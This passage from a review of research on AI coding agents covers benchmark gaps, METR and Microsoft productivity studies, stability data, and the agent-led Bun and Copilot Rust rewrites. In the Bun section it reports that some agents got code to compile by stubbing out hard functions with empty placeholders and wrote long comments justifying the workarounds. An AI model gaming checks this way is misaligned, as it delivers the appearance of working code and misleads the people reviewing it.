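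It is harder to tell whether the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers has narrowed, because scores on ordinary benchmarks also rose. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives results for seven models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE 1.1. DeepSWE's tests check only what the program does. Six of the models scored about 17 to 25 points lower on FrontierCode than on DeepSWE. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 53.3% on FrontierCode and 74.1% on DeepSWE.

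Those differences look similar to METR's 24 points, but this may be a coincidence. The two benchmarks have different tasks, and FrontierCode also deducts points for minor faults. The seventh model, Cognition's older SWE-1.7, scored 4 points higher on FrontierCode. A proper comparison would grade the same patches both ways, as METR did, and count how many pass the tests but fail another blocker.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a later, stricter version with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of these criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in similar code nearby. The instructions may not mention the second place, but a careful programmer would look for it.

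| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

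The two leading models lost about 10 points each, while the others lost 19 or more. Models that score close to the leaders on one test of mergeability can therefore be far behind on a harder one. Cognition sells coding agents and has an interest in these rankings, but its own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth among these eight.

A score of 45.5% should also be compared with an imperfect human record, since some human changes that maintainers had merged would probably fail these blockers too. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked cases in the originals, and one original contained a security hole. Similarly, METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches.

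## Speed and quality in working teams

An agent can produce a change that a maintainer would merge and still slow the developer down, if instructing and correcting the agent took longer than writing the code would have. Benchmarks don't measure that time. Researchers can measure whether agents save time by having developers do some of their work without AI, but developers have become less willing to agree to that.

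### METR's two speed trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

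The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 minutes when AI was allowed, and the developers would think it had taken about 80.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The models are long out of date, only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and people who know a project that well probably have the least to gain from help. The estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned that it was weak evidence about other settings or later models. The finding about self-assessment remains more useful, because it is a reason to distrust any speedup developers report in their own work.

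METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both results are consistent with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

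METR also calls the data unreliable, mainly because people avoided working without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

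Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves the five tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

Other problems are harder to correct for. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long the original task had taken. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

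### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Companies can avoid the problem of unwilling participants by studying people who choose to adopt a tool, but they lose the benefits of random assignment. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when many of them started using Claude Code or Copilot's command-line tool. It estimates that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they would have without the tools (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

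The researchers divided engineers who never used either tool into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier records to relate the adopters' output to that of these groups. They then used the model and the groups' output after the rollout to predict how much the adopters would have merged without the agents. The 24% is the difference between that prediction and what the adopters actually merged.

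This method removes the effects of anything that affected everyone, such as holidays. When the researchers tested it with a false rollout date three months early, they found no effect, as expected. But the method can't remove the effects of something that happened only to the adopters. Engineers had more than three times the odds of trying Copilot's tool when over a quarter of the colleagues in their wider group already used it. Adopters may therefore have clustered in certain teams, and a busy product launch in those teams could be mistaken for an effect of the agents.

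The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. This avoids comparing different people, but an engineer's work also varies from week to week. Someone who spends a week in planning meetings, for example, uses the agent less and merges less code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this result as an association for a similar reason.

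If pull requests stayed the same size and people worked the same hours, merging 24% more would mean spending about 19% less time on each. That is close to METR's figure for its returning developers, but the agreement may be a coincidence. METR compared work with AI to work without it, whereas Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so that study measured what command-line agents added to older AI tools.

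An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared by the third month. At Microsoft, the estimated gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Four months is too short to show whether the gain lasts for years.

Copilot users gained 25% in weeks when they used the tool at all, compared with 11% for Claude Code users. All three researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot. The two tools also went to different groups of engineers, so this comparison is weak evidence that Copilot is better.

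Randomized experiments have also produced mixed results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite earlier field experiments with AI tools that found no significant change in merged pull requests, and another that found a significant increase.

### Bugs, incidents and slower reviews

A count of merged pull requests also doesn't include any extra bugs. DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about how their teams deliver changes. Its 2025 report linked AI adoption to faster delivery but less stable delivery, which means more failed releases and unplanned repairs.

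Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, found a similar pattern in 2025 in activity records from over 10,000 developers. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer and they had 9% more bugs per developer. If those figures describe the same teams, the number of bugs per pull request fell by about 45%. Users would still run into more bugs because the teams shipped so many more changes.

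*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites team records with a larger increase in review time, of 441%. At the company that set out to double its output, however, the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took only about 16% longer.

These correlations are weak evidence that AI causes instability. A company that adopts AI quickly may also be hiring quickly or launching new products, and either could cause more incidents. A team that doubles its releases will have more failed ones even if each release is as safe as before. Survey respondents who are enthusiastic about AI may also describe their team's work differently from those who dislike it.

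The sponsors have different interests. Google sells AI coding tools, so a report of less stable delivery goes against its interests. Faros has more to gain from bad news because it sells software that measures reviews, and companies worried about slow reviews are more likely to buy it.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Some projects have reported far larger gains than these averages. Bun, a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript, had about 535,000 lines of code written in the programming language Zig. Many of its crashes came from mistakes in handling memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

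Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Bun's creator had agents translate the whole program in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5. The work had four main stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents.
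2. Agents translated three files as a trial and then all 1,448.
3. The first full attempt to compile the new code produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.
4. Agents ran Bun's tests and repaired whatever failed, until every test passed on all six versions of Bun for different operating systems and processors.

One agent wrote each piece of code and at least two others looked for faults in it. All of them were Claude, but the reviewers didn't see the author's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

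Bun's test suite made this possible. It had about 60,000 tests containing over a million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner did little of the coding but spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions. Early on, agents working in the same folder kept undoing one another's changes with Git commands, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, some agents got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

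Before merging, Sumner checked that the tests were actually running, tried Bun by hand and compared much of the new code with the old. The final change added over a million lines, so nobody could have read all of it closely in that time.

### What broke in Bun afterwards

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, all of which have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction to update a list of files was inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished releases. The code worked in testing, but in the released program the list stopped updating, and some web projects failed to reload.

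Another fault came from a temporary number that an agent never replaced. The old program could track about 8.4 million file names, but the new one could track only about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. A million checks missed these cases.

Nineteen faults is still a small number for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. But Sumner published that count less than two months after the merge, before the first full release, so people may have found more since. Claude Code had been using the new version since 17 June. Willison found a matching version number in an installed copy, which supports that part of the account.

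Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The first METR trial gives reason to be careful with such estimates, but an error as large as the one in that trial would hardly affect the gap between 11 days and a year. More importantly, Sumner would never have approved a year-long rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one by one. The agents therefore made a new project feasible rather than saving a year of work that the team would otherwise have done.

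### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub used agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, also says that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The two projects were organized very differently:

| | Bun | Copilot's agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 535,000 lines of Zig | Over 800,000 lines of new Rust |
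| Time | 11 days until the merge | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of running the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Order of work | Everything at once | One component at a time |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for one or two years |

Rewrites by hand often fall behind because other programmers keep adding features to the old version. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can stretch a nine-month plan to over two years. Sumner's project was too short for this to matter much. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub avoided the problem by putting each finished component straight into the main version, and that the team shipped 135 releases during the rewrite.

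GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense. Toub led the work and spent about three weeks on it, but teammates reviewed the changes and built the parts that connect the new software to other programs.

InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which works out at over 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers can't have read every line closely. Jovanović confirms that no human read all the new code. The team also relied on automated tests, and it could put each new component into use before starting the next because the old and new components could run together.

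GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic sells Claude, so both companies had a reason to publicize these projects. Companies are also less likely to write about projects they abandon.

### Which tasks are most like a benchmark

Agents that score high on benchmarks are most likely to do similarly well on real jobs that, like benchmark tasks, have written instructions and automatic tests, and where a failed run does little harm.

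**A complete test suite** lets an agent find its mistakes without taking up a person's time. When rewriting a program, a team without one can sometimes build it from the old version. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. It also introduces deliberate mistakes to see whether the tests catch them, as some benchmark makers do.

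**A clear specification** answers questions the agent would otherwise have to guess at. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program serves as the specification, but warns that agents tend to miss its hidden behavior. Some requirements aren't in the code at all. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) notes that other teams may depend on behavior in old systems that nobody wrote down. For example, the shop's accounting export might depend on whole-number prices.

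A new code base has fewer of these hidden requirements. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code, which would explain much of the disagreement between studies. They note that no study they reviewed was designed to test this. The slowdown in METR's first trial fits the idea, since the projects in that trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards.

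Two company reports also suggest that agents get more code merged in new projects than in mature ones. OpenAI reports that three engineers and their agents produced about a million lines of code and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months on a new project. Microsoft reports that its team merged 535 of the 878 pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent opened over ten months in the mature code behind .NET, a system for building and running software. But the two teams had different standards and tools, so the age of the code may explain little of the difference.

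The Bun and Copilot rewrites count against this idea, because both started from large existing programs. A new project makes it easier to avoid breaking old features, but Engineer's Codex considers new projects harder for agents, since somebody still has to decide how the program should work and often can't test whether the decision was right. The age of the code may therefore matter less than whether the agent has something to check its work against.

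**Easy reversal** limits the damage from a missed mistake. Sumner merged the Rust version well before releasing it, and users could stay on the old version. The online shop could make its price migration easier to reverse by adding the decimal column beside the old one, copying the prices across, and waiting a few weeks before deleting the old column.
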